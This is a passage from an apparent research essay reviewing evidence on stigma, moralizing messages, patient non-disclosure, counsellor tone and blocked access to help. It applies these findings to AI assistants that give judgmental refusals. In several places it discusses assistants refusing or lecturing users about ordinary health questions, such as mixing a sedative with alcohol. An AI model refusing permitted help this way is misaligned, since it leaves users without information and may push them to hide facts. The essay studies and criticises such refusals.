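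Brief advice from a doctor is a better comparison, because it is private and concerns the patient's own behaviour. Trials have found that even a few minutes of advice to stop smoking makes patients somewhat more likely to quit. The advice helps even though many smokers know that their doctor disapproves. But a doctor can say "I'd strongly advise you to stop" without suggesting that smoking is wrong, so the trials show that clear direction can work, not that moral criticism adds anything to it.

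In 2008, the ethicist Ronald Bayer suggested that tobacco might be an exception to the lesson many people in public health had drawn from HIV, that stigma always makes an epidemic worse because it keeps people away from testing and treatment. If stigma saved lives by leading people to quit smoking, he argued, public health officials could not rule it out on principle. They would have to weigh those lives against the suffering it caused.

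The legal scholar Scott Burris replied that Bayer had confused stigma with ordinary disapproval. A society can discourage smoking without treating smokers as lesser people, and Burris considered such treatment cruel whatever it achieves. Another objection is that the stigma is unfair because it falls mainly on poorer people, who in many rich countries are now the most likely to smoke and often find it hardest to quit.

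Burris's distinction fits the evidence fairly well, since the campaigns with good results did not need to degrade smokers. Bayer's argument is harder to dismiss on principle. Smoking has declined under taxes, bans, health warnings and growing disapproval all at once, and it is very hard to work out how much each contributed. This makes it hard to prove or disprove that stigma saved many lives.

### The anti-drug campaign

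The United States also ran an anti-drug campaign that failed. Congress appropriated more than $1.2 billion for the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign between 1998 and 2004, according to the Government Accountability Office's *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006). The advertisements were meant to keep young people from starting to use drugs and to persuade those already using them to cut down.

Westat, which evaluated the federal anti-drug media campaign, found that young people with more exposure to it later had weaker anti-drug norms and may have been more likely to start using marijuana. Those who already used marijuana were no more likely to quit or cut down. The unfavourable effect on starting was clearest in certain groups, including girls and children aged 12½ to 13, according to the government's review, as quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *No Significant Effects from Exposure to Federal Antidrug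 Media Campaign*.

Youth Today reported that the White House drug policy office pointed instead to surveys in which drug use was falling. This was a weak defence, because a national decline could have had many other causes. But Westat's evidence was also observational. It compared young people who recalled different amounts of advertising, and those who noticed or remembered more of it may have differed in other ways.

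This campaign's backfire may have had little to do with feeling judged, though critics of moralizing often cite it. *Study: Anti-Drug Ads Haven't Worked* (Barrett and Schaffhausen, 2008) reports that the evaluators suspected the advertisements had unintentionally given teenagers the impression that other kids were taking drugs. If they were right, the campaign failed because it made drug use look common among viewers' peers, even as it expressed adults' disapproval.

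The drug policy office later rebranded the campaign around independence and ambition, presenting staying off marijuana as a way to be one's own person. Slater and colleagues' later evaluation, quoted in Drug War Facts' *Evaluation of Revamped Media Campaign*, found that young people exposed to the campaign were less likely to start using marijuana, and it found no sign of the earlier backfire. Reactance theory would predict better results from a message that supports people's autonomy. Like the first evaluation, though, this one relied on young people's self-reports.

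### Which conditions matter

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the judgments differ in their target, audience and source, and in what the person can do next.

Condemning a person looks riskier than condemning an act. The most direct evidence is Kim and colleagues' experiment, which used an insult, and the theory of shame also supports this. In practice the two are hard to separate. The moralizing refusal in the sedative example calls the mixture irresponsible, which criticizes an act, but then tells users to ask themselves why they are doing it, which suggests something is wrong with them. Someone who is already ashamed of drinking may take any criticism of it as a judgment of their character.

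A public campaign can also deter people from taking up a habit, because most of its audience has not asked for help and many have not yet started. The gains that Farrelly and colleagues found were among people who had never smoked. Only the user sees an assistant's rebuke, so it can't deter anyone else. If a developer's assistant gave everyone the same rebuke, it might still influence what people think is acceptable, but only among those who ask. Many of them will already have the problem, and Westat found no benefit for young people in that position.

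The speaker probably matters too, though the argument for this rests more on theory. Patients often know their doctor and have reason to think the doctor wants them to be well. People can restore a threatened freedom by disparaging the source of the threat, which is presumably easier with a stranger or a machine than with someone they trust. Rosenberg and colleagues also note that people resist more when they think someone is trying hard to persuade them. But most experiments on reactance varied the wording and not the speaker, so they don't show how much trust would help.

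A rebuke is less likely to provoke reactance if it comes with an easy alternative. In *Antecedents to psychological reactance* (2015), an online experiment with 814 people, offering a choice of what to do reduced reactance, most of all when the message was highly threatening. The sedative user might be offered the choice of ringing a pharmacist now or leaving the tablet until morning.

Having other places to ask may also weaken the reaction. Brehm expected people to react more strongly when they lose the only thing that can meet a need, although few studies have tested this. If he was right, users with nowhere else to ask will mind a refusal most, and they may give up if trying again doesn't get them an answer. A teenager who doesn't dare ask any adult about drugs could be in that position.

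## Do patients who expect judgment hide things and stay away?

Many patients hide things from their doctors, and fear of being lectured is one of the most common reasons they give. People who use drugs also describe putting off care, or leaving early, because of how they expect staff to treat them. It is much harder to show that fear of judgment causes this behaviour, because patients often have other reasons to keep quiet, such as worry about the police or about what goes in their medical record.

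Expecting a rebuke can stop a patient from disclosing something in the first place, so even a doctor who would have been kind may never learn what the patient left out.

### What patients leave out

In *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (2018), Levy, Scherer and colleagues asked two groups of American adults whether they had ever avoided telling a clinician any of seven things, such as that they ate badly, had taken someone else's prescription medicine or hadn't understood the instructions. Of the 2,011 people in the first group, whose average age was 36, 81.1% had withheld at least one of the seven. Of the 2,499 people in the second group, who were all 50 or over, 61.4% had.

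People who had withheld something could then tick as many reasons as applied. The most common was not wanting to be judged or lectured, which the younger group chose 81.8% of the time and the older group 64.1%. Levy and colleagues offered that reason for health behaviours such as a poor diet, but not for the two most common omissions, disagreeing with the clinician's recommendation and not understanding the instructions. Those two made up more than 40% of everything people said they had withheld, so the figures don't show that four in five patients who hide something do so for fear of a lecture.

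The second most common reason, given by 75.7% of the younger group and 61.1% of the older, was not wanting to hear how bad the behaviour was for them. This makes it harder to blame tone, because a kinder doctor would still have to give that warning. Many people must have chosen both this reason and the most common one, and the survey can't show which mattered more.

In *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2019) separately analysed the same two groups' answers to questions about depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse and sexual assault. Among people who had experienced at least one of these, 47.5% of the younger group and 40.0% of the older group had kept at least one from a clinician. More than a third of those who had experienced suicidal thoughts had hidden them.

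| Reason for withholding | Everyday health matters (younger / older group) | Depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse or assault (younger / older group) |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't want a judgment or lecture | 81.8% / 64.1% | 66.4% / 53.4% |
| Embarrassment | 60.9% / 49.9% | 72.7% / 70.9% |
| Didn't want to make a difficult change or have difficult follow-up | 32.7% / 35.2% | 62.4% / 51.1% |
| Didn't want it in the medical record | 34.5% / 30.6% | 57.1% / 52.7% |

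On more serious subjects, embarrassment overtook fear of judgment, and practical consequences mattered far more. The older group worried about their medical record almost exactly as often as about being lectured. Someone who admits to suicidal thoughts may have to take antidepressants or see a therapist, even if the clinician is gentle.

In both analyses, women and younger people were more likely to have withheld information. People in worse health usually were too, even though they are at the greatest risk when a doctor lacks information.

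### People with drug and alcohol problems

Drug use carries more stigma than a poor diet, and the reported effects are more serious. In *Stigma from healthcare professionals and care-limiting behaviors*, Luderer, Stockreiter and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 inpatients on an addiction unit in Frankfurt, about three-quarters of them dependent on alcohol. Almost half (49.6%) agreed that for a long time they hadn't dared to tell medical staff about their substance use because they feared staff would treat them worse for their addiction. 36.1% agreed that the same fear made them reluctant to seek medical help when they were ill, and 29.4% that it had once led them to break off a treatment.

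The 36.1% may include patients who were reluctant to get treatment but still went, although Luderer and colleagues describe the group as people who avoided necessary treatment. With only 119 patients, each percentage could be off by about nine points in either direction. Cost is unlikely to explain the results, since Germany has universal health care.

Patients who had internalized more of the stigma were more likely to report all three behaviours. A patient whose internalized-stigma score was higher than three-quarters of the group's had 5.6 times the odds of having hidden their substance use, compared with a patient whose score was higher than only a quarter of the group's. The odds are the chance that a patient hid it divided by the chance that they didn't. (The paper's discussion gives 2.54, but the larger figure follows from its regression results.) Some of this link arises because the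 stigma scale includes questions about discrimination and social withdrawal, and a patient who reports withdrawing from people will tend to report withdrawing from doctors.

Studies that recruit in hospital wards also tend to miss people who stay away from hospitals. Pollini, Paquette and colleagues (2025), in *Drug-related stigma among people who inject drugs*, partly avoided this problem by recruiting 336 people through syringe services and personal referrals in two West Virginia counties. In the past six months, 70% of participants in one county and 49% in the other had needed health care but not sought it. People with higher scores on a new stigma scale were more likely to have not sought care they needed, with odds ratios of 1.47 and 1.61.

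Pollini and colleagues adjusted those ratios only for age and gender. More than 80% of the participants were homeless or in unstable housing. This makes it harder to get to a clinic and also attracts contempt, so some of the association may have little to do with how doctors speak to people.

Other researchers have asked people directly whether stigma kept them away from services. In a study by Suprasert and colleagues, included in the systematic review *The Association Between HIV and Substance Use Stigma and Attitudes and Utilization*, 56% of people who had injected drugs said perceived stigma had led them to delay or avoid medical or other services in the past year.

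### How people conceal drug use

Interviews show that patients often conceal things selectively. Ellis, Walters and colleagues interviewed 20 people in rural Illinois for *Breaching Trust* (2020). One of them, Anthony, said he would tell the truth about his drug use if he had trouble breathing but lie if he had broken a rib. Another, Kelly, said she didn't mention her drug use until she had to.

Partial honesty can be a reasonable strategy, but patients don't always know which facts matter. One of the Frankfurt patients was drunk when they told a hospital doctor that they didn't drink. That night the patient went into alcohol withdrawal, which can be fatal if untreated, and had to call the night doctor, confess and ask for medication. Afterwards, the patient felt that staff ignored them or handled them roughly.

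Some people hide their drug use because being honest about it has gone badly before. *Insights for the substance use disorder care continuum* (Combs, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) includes an interview with Kaley, a methamphetamine user who wanted to tell doctors the truth but had found that they then judged her and treated her badly. A patient in Frankfurt spoke only of depression on the phone, then mentioned alcohol at the first therapy appointment. The therapist was angry at not having heard about it sooner. Patients who expect such reactions may be right, in which case telling them not to worry would be bad advice.

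Patients who expect judgment also commonly delay care. One of the Illinois interviewees was too embarrassed to get help for an abscess caused by injecting, and another said he would see a doctor only if he was in extreme pain. In *They look at us like junkies*, an interview study in New York, 19 of 32 people who injected drugs feared stigma or discrimination, and a 25-year-old woman would go back to her usual doctor only in a true emergency.

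Nathalie Stüben, a co-author of the Frankfurt study, never sought treatment for her drinking problem. She went to a clinic after knocking out a tooth while drunk, but couldn't imagine bringing up her drinking. She recalls a disparaging look from the staff and wonders whether kinder words would have spared her some painful years. She also writes that she already despised herself, so the staff's attitude was at most part of the problem.

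Some patients who avoid one service get care at another. Patients in *Perceived healthcare stigma among patients in opioid substitution treatment* avoided ordinary health centres but felt safer at addiction clinics and needle exchanges, where some got help with other health problems. Others went without help, including a woman who had stopped seeking treatment for her panic attacks because she expected staff to assume that she wanted drugs.

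Not everyone who has been shamed gives up, either. Participants in *Motivations, facilitators and barriers to accessing hepatitis C treatment*, a study of people who inject drugs in two South African cities, had been treated appallingly. One man waited all night with a badly swollen arm, and the doctor then told him that other people had real sicknesses. Even so, all but one of the participants wanted to attend their appointments. People who want to attend don't always manage to, but the study suggests that people will put up with a lot of contempt to get a treatment they value.

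These interviews are good evidence of how people hide things, but not of how many do. Price, McGowan and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the impact of stigma on the health of inclusion health groups*, found that stigma was a consistent barrier to care across 28 qualitative studies, 21 of them about people who use drugs. But they searched for studies of how stigma affects health, so they were unlikely to find many people for whom it made no difference.

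### Seeking help for mental illness

Researchers have measured stigma's effect on help-seeking more systematically for mental illness, where it looks small. Schnyder, Panczak and colleagues (2017), in *Association between mental health-related stigma and active help-seeking*, combined 27 studies with 31,677 participants from the general population. They included only studies that measured whether people had actually sought help, because many who say they would see a professional never do.

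The table gives their results as odds ratios. A ratio below 1 means that people with more stigma were less likely to seek help. The last column converts each ratio into a number of people, assuming that 30 in every 100 would otherwise have sought help.

| What the studies measured | Odds ratio (95% interval) | People in 100 who would seek help |
|---|---|---|
| Negative attitudes to seeking help | 0.80 (0.73–0.88) | 26 |
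| Stigmatizing views of people with mental illness | 0.82 (0.69–0.98) | 26 |
| Self-stigma | 0.88 (0.76–1.03) | 27 |
| Belief that the public looks down on people with mental illness | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) | 29 |

The conversion is rough because the studies used different scales, but even the strongest association amounts to about four fewer people in 100 seeking help. That association doesn't reflect stigma alone, because the measure of attitudes includes confidence that treatment will work, and people who think therapy is useless have a reason to avoid it whether or not they fear stigma.

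The last two rows come closest to measuring fear of judgment. Neither shows a clear effect, but both are imperfect tests. A person can believe that most people look down on mental illness and still trust their own doctor. Most self-stigma studies used a single question about embarrassment, which may be too crude to detect much.

An earlier systematic review by Clement and colleagues also concluded that the impact of stigma on help-seeking was "at best modest", according to *Dominant Cultural and Personal Stigma Beliefs*.

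A third or more of the Frankfurt patients said that stigma held them back, yet this effect is small. Part of the reason is that those patients had severe addictions, while Schnyder and colleagues left out clinical samples. The two studies also measured different things. Luderer and colleagues asked people whether fear had ever affected what they did, while Schnyder and colleagues compared people who had more stigma with people who had less. Someone who dreads an appointment and goes anyway can truthfully report being reluctant, but won't lower the rate of help-seeking.

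### Lectures, records and the police

People who use illegal drugs can risk arrest and loss of privacy, as well as disapproval, when they seek care. One woman told Ellis and colleagues that hospital staff had called the police on her brother after he failed a drug test, and that he went to jail. She also said that a counsellor had repeated what she said in sessions to people in the community, including her mother. In another interview, a woman recalled an overdose at which the others present didn't want to call an ambulance because there were drugs in the house. A participant in the study by Combs and colleagues also said that people may go to jail if they call for help, a risk that friendlier paramedics would not remove.

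Patients may also lie because they fear being refused treatment, a motive that studies of stigma tend to fold into fear of judgment. Several of the Illinois interviewees said that doctors who knew about their drug use had left their pain untreated. Anthony, who had a broken rib, probably planned to lie because he might not get painkillers if he told the truth. If so, he feared a refusal more than a rebuke. The Frankfurt questionnaire can't be used to separate the two fears either, because "worse treatment" could mean a sneer, a longer wait or no medication.

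One study lets us roughly compare these fears. In *Defining culturally safe primary care for people who use substances*, Urbanoski, Pauly and colleagues (2020) asked people in British Columbia with experience of drug or alcohol problems to complete the sentence "I would feel safe going to the doctor if…". Participants then rated the resulting 73 statements from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). Knowing that the doctor wouldn't treat them badly or lecture them about drugs averaged 4.44, compared with 4.54 for confidentiality, 4.20 for staying out of trouble with the law, and 3.84 for knowing that the doctor wouldn't take their children away.

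Participants rated a lecture as about as important as a breach of confidentiality. This comparison is weak evidence, since they rated nearly everything as important and the statement about lectures also mentioned bad treatment. The average rating for losing children probably combines strong fear among parents with indifference among everyone else.

The better evidence that judgment matters by itself comes from patients who hide everyday habits that wouldn't cost them custody of a child or get them in trouble with the police. In the 2018 survey, more than a fifth of both groups had hidden a lack of exercise, and about as many had hidden a poor diet. As a reason for hiding everyday matters like these, people cited not wanting a lecture about twice as often as they cited concern about the medical record.

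### Cause and effect

All of this evidence relies on patients' own accounts of why they kept quiet, and Levy and colleagues acknowledge that patients may have come up with their reasons afterwards. Fear of a lecture is also easier to admit than "I couldn't face changing", because it puts some of the blame on the doctor. Not being able to face change may therefore be the real reason more often than the survey suggests.

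The associations could also arise because avoiding care leads to stigma. Someone who avoids doctors for years is more likely to arrive with an advanced infection at an emergency department, where staff may be at their least patient.

Studies that follow people over time can help resolve this, but there are few and they disagree. *Dominant Cultural and Personal Stigma Beliefs* describes two of them. Expecting stigma did not predict whether people later used services in the study by Jorm and colleagues, but it did in the one by Rüsch and colleagues. Only four of the 27 studies that Schnyder and colleagues combined followed people over time. In those four, negative attitudes to seeking help still predicted less help-seeking, but stigmatizing views of people with mental illness did not.

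The most convincing test would be to reduce the stigma and see whether more people come forward. *The effectiveness of interventions for reducing stigma related to substance use disorders* (Livingston, Milne and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 13 studies of attempts to reduce stigma, two of them randomized trials. Many of the attempts worked. For example, a form of group therapy reduced drug users' shame, and contact with patients improved medical students' attitudes. But the studies measured attitudes and feelings, so they can't show whether anyone then sought more care. Livingston and colleagues also mention speculation that reducing stigma might weaken people's motivation to get help, though they knew of no evidence for it. Their review is old, and later trials may have done better.

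The evidence that patients who expect judgment hide things is therefore stronger than the evidence that they stay away. People hide even harmless-sounding habits, and they commonly say they did so to avoid a lecture. In the general population, stigma seems to have only a slight effect on whether people seek help. The effect may be much larger among people with addictions, but in that group it is hardest to separate the fear of a harsh tone from the fear of everything else they could lose.

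An AI assistant can't take anyone's children away, but it can refuse to help. If users learn that it won't discuss a sedative once they mention alcohol, they have the same reason to leave out the four drinks as Anthony had for lying about his drug use, even if the assistant refuses politely.

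## Does a counsellor's tone change what clients do?

Experiments show fairly well that clients argue more when a counsellor confronts them. It is much less certain that they go on to drink more or stop coming. The experiments are small and old, but unlike the surveys of patients who hide things from doctors, they don't depend on people's own explanations of their behaviour.

### Switching styles within a session

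*Therapist Behavior as a Determinant for Client Noncompliance* (Patterson and Forgatch, 1985) used videotapes of therapy sessions to examine how clients reacted to what therapists did. In the first of its two studies, clients were more likely to be uncooperative just after the therapist taught or confronted them, and less likely just after the therapist supported them or helped them to talk.

That pattern can't prove that the therapist's behaviour was the cause, because therapists may lecture clients who are already being difficult. There is some evidence that clients influence therapists too. In *A functional analysis of resistance during parent training therapy*, which covers the treatment of 70 children at the Oregon Social Learning Center, parents' resistance changed how therapists behaved.

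In Patterson and Forgatch's second study, an experiment, therapists taught and confronted clients less for a stretch, then more, and then repeated the sequence. The researchers compared each client only with themselves, so a stubborn personality could not explain a difference between the stretches. According to Miller and Rose's *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, clients' resistance rose when therapists taught and confronted more and fell when they did less of both. Miller (2023), in *The evolution of motivational interviewing*, cites a 2010 experiment by Glynn and Moyers that used the same design and also found that counsellors could raise or lower resistance.

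This is good evidence of cause and effect, but it covers only how clients react during the session. It also doesn't isolate the effect of a harsh tone, because Patterson and Forgatch varied teaching and confronting together. Teaching, such as calmly explaining how to handle a tantrum, isn't moralizing, yet clients in the first study resisted it too. Some users may therefore resist an assistant's safety advice even if it contains no judgment.

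### Drinkers assigned to one style or the other

In *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993) tracked what clients did after seeing a counsellor. They offered 42 problem drinkers (18 women and 24 men) a two-session "check-up" in which a counsellor assessed their drinking and told them how their results compared with other people's. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an immediate confrontational check-up, an immediate client-centred check-up, or a waiting list.

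The same counsellors delivered both styles. In the confrontational style, they tried to persuade clients that they needed to change and challenged any objections. In the client-centred style, they reflected back what clients said and drew out clients' own concerns. Since both groups received the same kind of information, the trial comes close to testing tone alone.

| Result | Type of evidence |
|---|---|
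| People who had an immediate check-up cut down more than those on the waiting list | Randomized |
| Clients resisted about twice as much in the confrontational style | Randomized |
| The two styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking | Randomized |
| Drinking fell by 57% within six weeks and stayed down for a year | Before and after |
| Clients who resisted more drank more at 6, 12 and 24 months | Correlational |
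| Clients whose counsellors confronted them more drank more a year later (*r* = 0.65) | Correlational |

The last result is the most striking, and *Therapist Effects in Addiction Treatment*, a page on William Miller's website, sums it up as "the more the therapist confronted, the more the client drank". But counsellors may have confronted some clients more because those clients had worse drinking problems. The researchers also coded several kinds of therapist behaviour and found that only one predicted drinking. A correlation picked out this way from a small sample is likely to be too high.

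The researchers did not find that the group assigned to confrontation did worse, although it should have if confronting people made them drink that much more. But with an average of 14 people per group, they had a good chance of detecting only a very large difference, of about a standard deviation. The trial therefore can't rule out that confrontation does moderate harm, but it gives no evidence that a harsh tone cancelled the benefit of useful information.

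Miller had hoped that the check-up would lead more people to enter treatment. Miller and Rose report that in an earlier randomized trial, the check-up had no effect, compared with a waiting list, on whether people sought treatment, and that people cut down on their own instead. So even a gentle conversation may not lead more people to seek help, although someone who has already cut down may need less help.

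### How motivational interviewing handles disagreement

The client-centred style in that trial was an early form of motivational interviewing. Miller developed the method in 1982 with a group of therapists in Norway. They played their own difficult clients while he counselled them, and kept interrupting to ask why he had said something. His answers led to the method's main rule, that the client should be the one to argue for change.

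The reasoning is that most people with a drinking problem have mixed feelings about it. If the counsellor argues for stopping, the client will tend to argue for carrying on, and may come to believe that argument more by saying it aloud.

Miller and his colleagues used to call all such opposition "resistance" but now divide it into two kinds. "Sustain talk" is the client's arguments for staying the same, which they regard as a normal part of having mixed feelings. "Discord" is trouble between the client and the counsellor, and clients often express it in statements containing the word "you", such as "You can't tell me what to do."

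Suppose the person with the lorazepam tells a counsellor, "I only take one after a drink when I can't sleep, and it's never done me any harm." A confrontational counsellor might answer, "That's what people say until they stop breathing. You need to face up to what you're doing." The client might reply defensively, "You don't know anything about my life." The conversation has then moved from sustain talk to discord. The Center for Care Innovations' *Glossary of MI Terms* calls this mistake the "blaming trap", in which the counsellor looks for fault instead of working on change.

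A counsellor using motivational interviewing might say, "It gets you to sleep, and so far nothing has gone wrong. What made you bring it up today?" The client might then admit that waking up confused last week frightened them, and so state a reason to stop in their own words. To add the medical warning, the counsellor could use Ask–Tell–Ask, a sequence the psychologist Theresa Moyers recommends in *Client centered therapy skills and Treatment Engagement*, a recorded webinar from the American Academy of Addiction Psychiatry. The counsellor asks whether the client would like to know why doctors worry about the mixture, explains why, and asks what the client makes of it.

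The second counsellor gives the same warning as the first but takes several turns to reach it, which would be too slow for someone who already has the tablet in their hand.

In motivational interviewing, the counsellor deliberately draws out one side of the client's mixed feelings, so the method is not neutral. Miller advises against going through the pros and cons equally, because experiments suggest that this weakens the commitment of people who are undecided. People who are already keen to change do better with a plan, and motivational interviewing can slow them down. A user who asks whether a dose is safe and is ready to act on the answer probably just needs the answer.

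Warmth may not be enough without this steering. Miller describes a randomized trial by Sellman and colleagues in which client-centred counselling alone did no better than a control condition, while the full method did. In a similar trial by Morgenstern and colleagues, people who got the full method changed faster, but the two groups were at about the same point by the end of treatment. These results suggest that making an assistant's refusals kinder without making them more helpful might not change users' behaviour much.

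### Does the gentler method work better?

Miller and Rose report that in three early trials, people who had a single session of motivational interviewing before ordinary addiction treatment were twice as likely to be fully abstinent three to six months later.

The larger body of evidence is less impressive. The 2023 Cochrane review *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs, or both?* combines 93 randomized trials with 22,776 participants. The table shows differences in substance use in standard deviations. A positive number favours motivational interviewing, and † marks results too uncertain to rule out no difference.

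| Compared with | Straight after | Short term | Medium term | Long term | Certainty of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12† | Low or very low |
| Usual treatment | −0.14 | 0.07† | 0.12 | 0.06† | Low (very low straight after) |
| Assessment and feedback | No data | 0.09† | 0.24 | 0.24 | Moderate (low in short term) |
| Another active treatment | 0.07† | 0.05† | 0.08† | 0.03† | Low |

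The best-supported benefit of motivational interviewing is a reduction in substance use of 0.24 standard deviations compared with assessment and feedback. People in that comparison group got reading material and could ask questions, but had no counselling. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had motivational interviewing would be using less about 57% of the time. Motivational interviewing did no better than other active treatments at any point, and it did slightly worse than usual care straight after treatment. Cochrane's reviewers judged 69 of the 93 trials to be at high risk of bias.

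Usual care in these trials included advising people to stop, so plain advice seems to work about as well as a method designed to avoid telling people what to do. But because usual care is not the same as confrontation, the review can't show what happens when staff shame people, and its weak results don't prove that tone is unimportant.

The reviewers also looked at whether people stayed in treatment, which bears more directly on whether judgment drives them away. Across 12 trials with 1,945 people, motivational interviewing kept no more people in treatment than other active treatments did (−0.04, moderate certainty). Again, the counsellors in the comparison groups may have been friendly too.

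Miller argues that asking whether motivational interviewing works is too simple, because results vary so much between counsellors and places. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of trials have reported significant benefits, and better delivery tends to produce better results. In one trial that found no effect, staff seem to have used the techniques in an authoritarian way. Pointing to poor delivery is a reasonable defence, and Cochrane's reviewers also want future trials to check that counsellors used the method. But it makes the method harder to test, because supporters can explain any failure this way.

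Tone may matter more for some clients than for others. Project MATCH, a trial with 1,726 people with alcohol problems, found that four sessions of a treatment based on motivational interviewing worked about as well as 12 sessions of either of two other therapies. Most of the researchers' predictions about which clients would do best in which treatment failed, but angrier clients did benefit more from the gentler, motivational treatment, as predicted. A later study by Karno and Longabaugh found that clients who were high in anger and reactance did poorly with therapists whose style clashed with motivational interviewing.

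### Empathic counsellors

Other researchers have compared counsellors instead of methods. In *Is low therapist empathy toxic?*, Moyers and Miller review research on addiction treatment and link confrontation and low empathy to more drop-out and relapse, and to a weaker relationship between counsellor and client. They define empathy as the skill of understanding what a client is saying, which a counsellor usually shows by reflecting it back.

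The most striking evidence comes from a 1980 study of nine therapists who gave problem drinkers behavioural treatment. Three supervisors observed the therapists and ranked them by empathy. The rankings had a correlation of 0.82 with clients' drinking outcomes at six months, 0.71 at one year and 0.51 at two years. The share of clients with good outcomes ranged from 25% to 100% across therapists.

The researchers had also randomly assigned some drinkers to go home with a self-help book, and 60% of them did well. Five therapists' clients did better than the readers, and one therapist's clients did equally well. The other three therapists' clients did worse, and might have been better off with only the book.

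With only nine therapists, a correlation of 0.82 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.95. Nobody assigned therapists to be empathic, so the more empathic ones may also have been better at other parts of the job. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011) found a much weaker link in a meta-analysis of psychotherapy in general, with an average correlation of 0.31 across 59 samples and 3,599 clients. That would account for about a tenth of the variation in how clients fared, compared with two-thirds in the 1980 study.

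Empathy is also hard to reduce to a set phrase. Elliott (2023), in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, concludes that reflecting back what a client has said has no inherent benefit, and that timing, delivery and adjustment to the client are critical. An assistant that opens every refusal with "That sounds really hard" would use the technique without attending to any of these.

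### What a label does to clinicians

Wording can also change how helpers see the people they are meant to help. Kelly and Westerhoff (2010), in *Does it matter how we refer to individuals with substance-related conditions?*, gave 516 clinicians at two mental health conferences a short description of a patient. Some, chosen at random, read about "a substance abuser", and the others read about someone "having a substance use disorder".

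Those who read "substance abuser" agreed more that the patient was personally to blame and that punitive measures should follow. The two groups did not differ in how much they saw the patient as a threat to others or as a victim who needed treatment. About two-thirds of the clinicians had doctorates, so training evidently doesn't remove the effect.

Kelly and Westerhoff tested clinicians, not patients, so their experiment can't show whether hearing the label makes people less willing to seek help. It does suggest that patients have some reason to fear worse treatment once staff see them as drug users.

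### From the counselling room to a single reply

The immediate pushback is the finding most likely to apply to AI assistants, because Patterson and Forgatch recorded how clients reacted to what the therapist had just said, which resembles a user's reaction to one reply. The findings about drinking a year later apply less well, because one message is a small part of a year. A single message could still matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to take a tablet tonight, but none of these experiments tested that kind of decision.

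The counsellors in these experiments were also trying to help. The drinkers in the confrontational group heard things they didn't want to hear, but they also learned how their drinking compared with other people's. A user who gets a moralizing refusal may get only the judgment. The counselling trials are therefore most relevant to replies that combine judgment with useful advice, and can't show the effect of judgment without help.

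Written help can change behaviour without a counsellor. *The Drinker's Check-up* (Hester, Squires and Delaney, 2005) tested a computer version of the check-up with 61 problem drinkers, who were randomly assigned to use it immediately or after four weeks. Participants halved their drinking and kept it down for a year, but because the second group waited only four weeks, the randomized comparison covers only the first month. The program was also much longer and more structured than a chatbot's reply.

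But people don't always read what they are given. In *An experimental test of three methods of alcohol risk reduction* (1992), young adults cut down their drinking about equally whether the researchers assigned them to a six-week class, a self-help manual or a single hour with a professional. But so many of those given the manual failed to follow it that the researchers doubted its usefulness. Users could easily skip safety advice at the end of a long refusal too.

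How people come to counselling also matters. Miller's group advertised its check-up to people already wondering whether alcohol was harming them, so these clients had in effect asked for an opinion on their drinking. Someone who asks an assistant about a dose has not asked for an opinion and may resent getting one. Other clients come because an agency has sent them. *Observation of client resistance*, a study of 27 families in treatment for problems with managing their children, found that resistance varied with whether the family had come by choice and with how likely it was to finish treatment. Nine of the 27 families dropped out.

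A counsellor can change course when a client begins to resist, but someone writing a single reply has to choose every word before seeing any reaction. Miller and Rose describe a similar problem in a trial of motivational interviewing that found no benefit. The linguist Paul Amrhein studied recordings of the sessions and found that the 28% of clients who had poor results became less committed to stopping drugs when the counsellor presented their assessment results, and again when the counsellor asked them to agree to a plan. A skilled counsellor might have slowed down, but the treatment manual, which Miller had written, required counsellors to carry on.

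An assistant can adapt only if the user sends another message. Counsellors usually get more chances to repair the damage, but they have to notice it first. *The one that got away*, a study of therapists whose patients suddenly stopped coming, cites earlier work by the same researchers in which therapists usually rated the relationship as good even when the patient later quit.

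## Where do people go when a source of help turns them away?

Many people who lose access to one source find another, but the share varies widely. Whether they come to more harm depends largely on how dangerous the new source is. Many people who misused a popular painkiller moved to heroin when they could no longer crush the pills, and total deaths did not fall. When governments restrict access to common means of suicide, many people don't look for a substitute, and the restrictions save lives.

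The evidence comes from cases in which a company, a government or a health service opened or closed access to something. These cases provide evidence on whether people who leave reach another source and whether that source is worse. None of them compared a harsh refusal with a polite one, so they provide little evidence about whether people notice a judgment, feel hurt by it or leave because of it.

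The diversion share helps in comparing the cases. Suppose that everyone who leaves a source either moves to one particular alternative or gives up the activity and its risks. Call the diversion share *d*, the risk to each user of the old source *h*₁ and the risk to each user of the alternative *h*₂. Closing the old source then increases harm among those who leave if:

*d* × *h*₂ > *h*₁

If the alternative is five times as dangerous, the closure does net harm once more than 20% of the people who leave move there. The closure reduces harm even if everyone moves to an alternative that is half as dangerous.

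### Blocked websites

The most complete figures on where people go concern adult websites. Since 2023, twenty-five American states have brought in laws requiring these sites to check visitors' ages. Pornhub and some other prominent sites responded by blocking everyone in those states, while other sites ignored the laws. In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) used individuals' browsing records to work out what happened to each 100 hours that people had previously spent on the top adult sites.

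| What happened to the time | Hours | Share of blocked hours |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that never blocked anyone | 50 | – |
| Stayed on blocked sites, through a VPN that hides the user's location | 30 | 60% |
| Moved from blocked sites to sites that ignored the law | 10 | 20% |
| No longer spent on adult sites | 10 | 20% |

Users still spent most of the blocked time on the original sites. Of the 20 hours they didn't spend there, half went to another site, a diversion share of 50%. These are shares of time, not people, so a few heavy users could account for much of the movement. Rewording a request that an assistant has refused is similar to using a VPN, because the user gets around the barrier and stays with the same source.

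Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, studied the same laws using Google searches. They combined data from states without such laws to estimate what would have happened without the laws in the states that passed them. Three months after a law passed, searches for the main site that complied were down 51%, searches for a large site that did not comply were up 48.1%, and searches for VPN services were up 23.6%.

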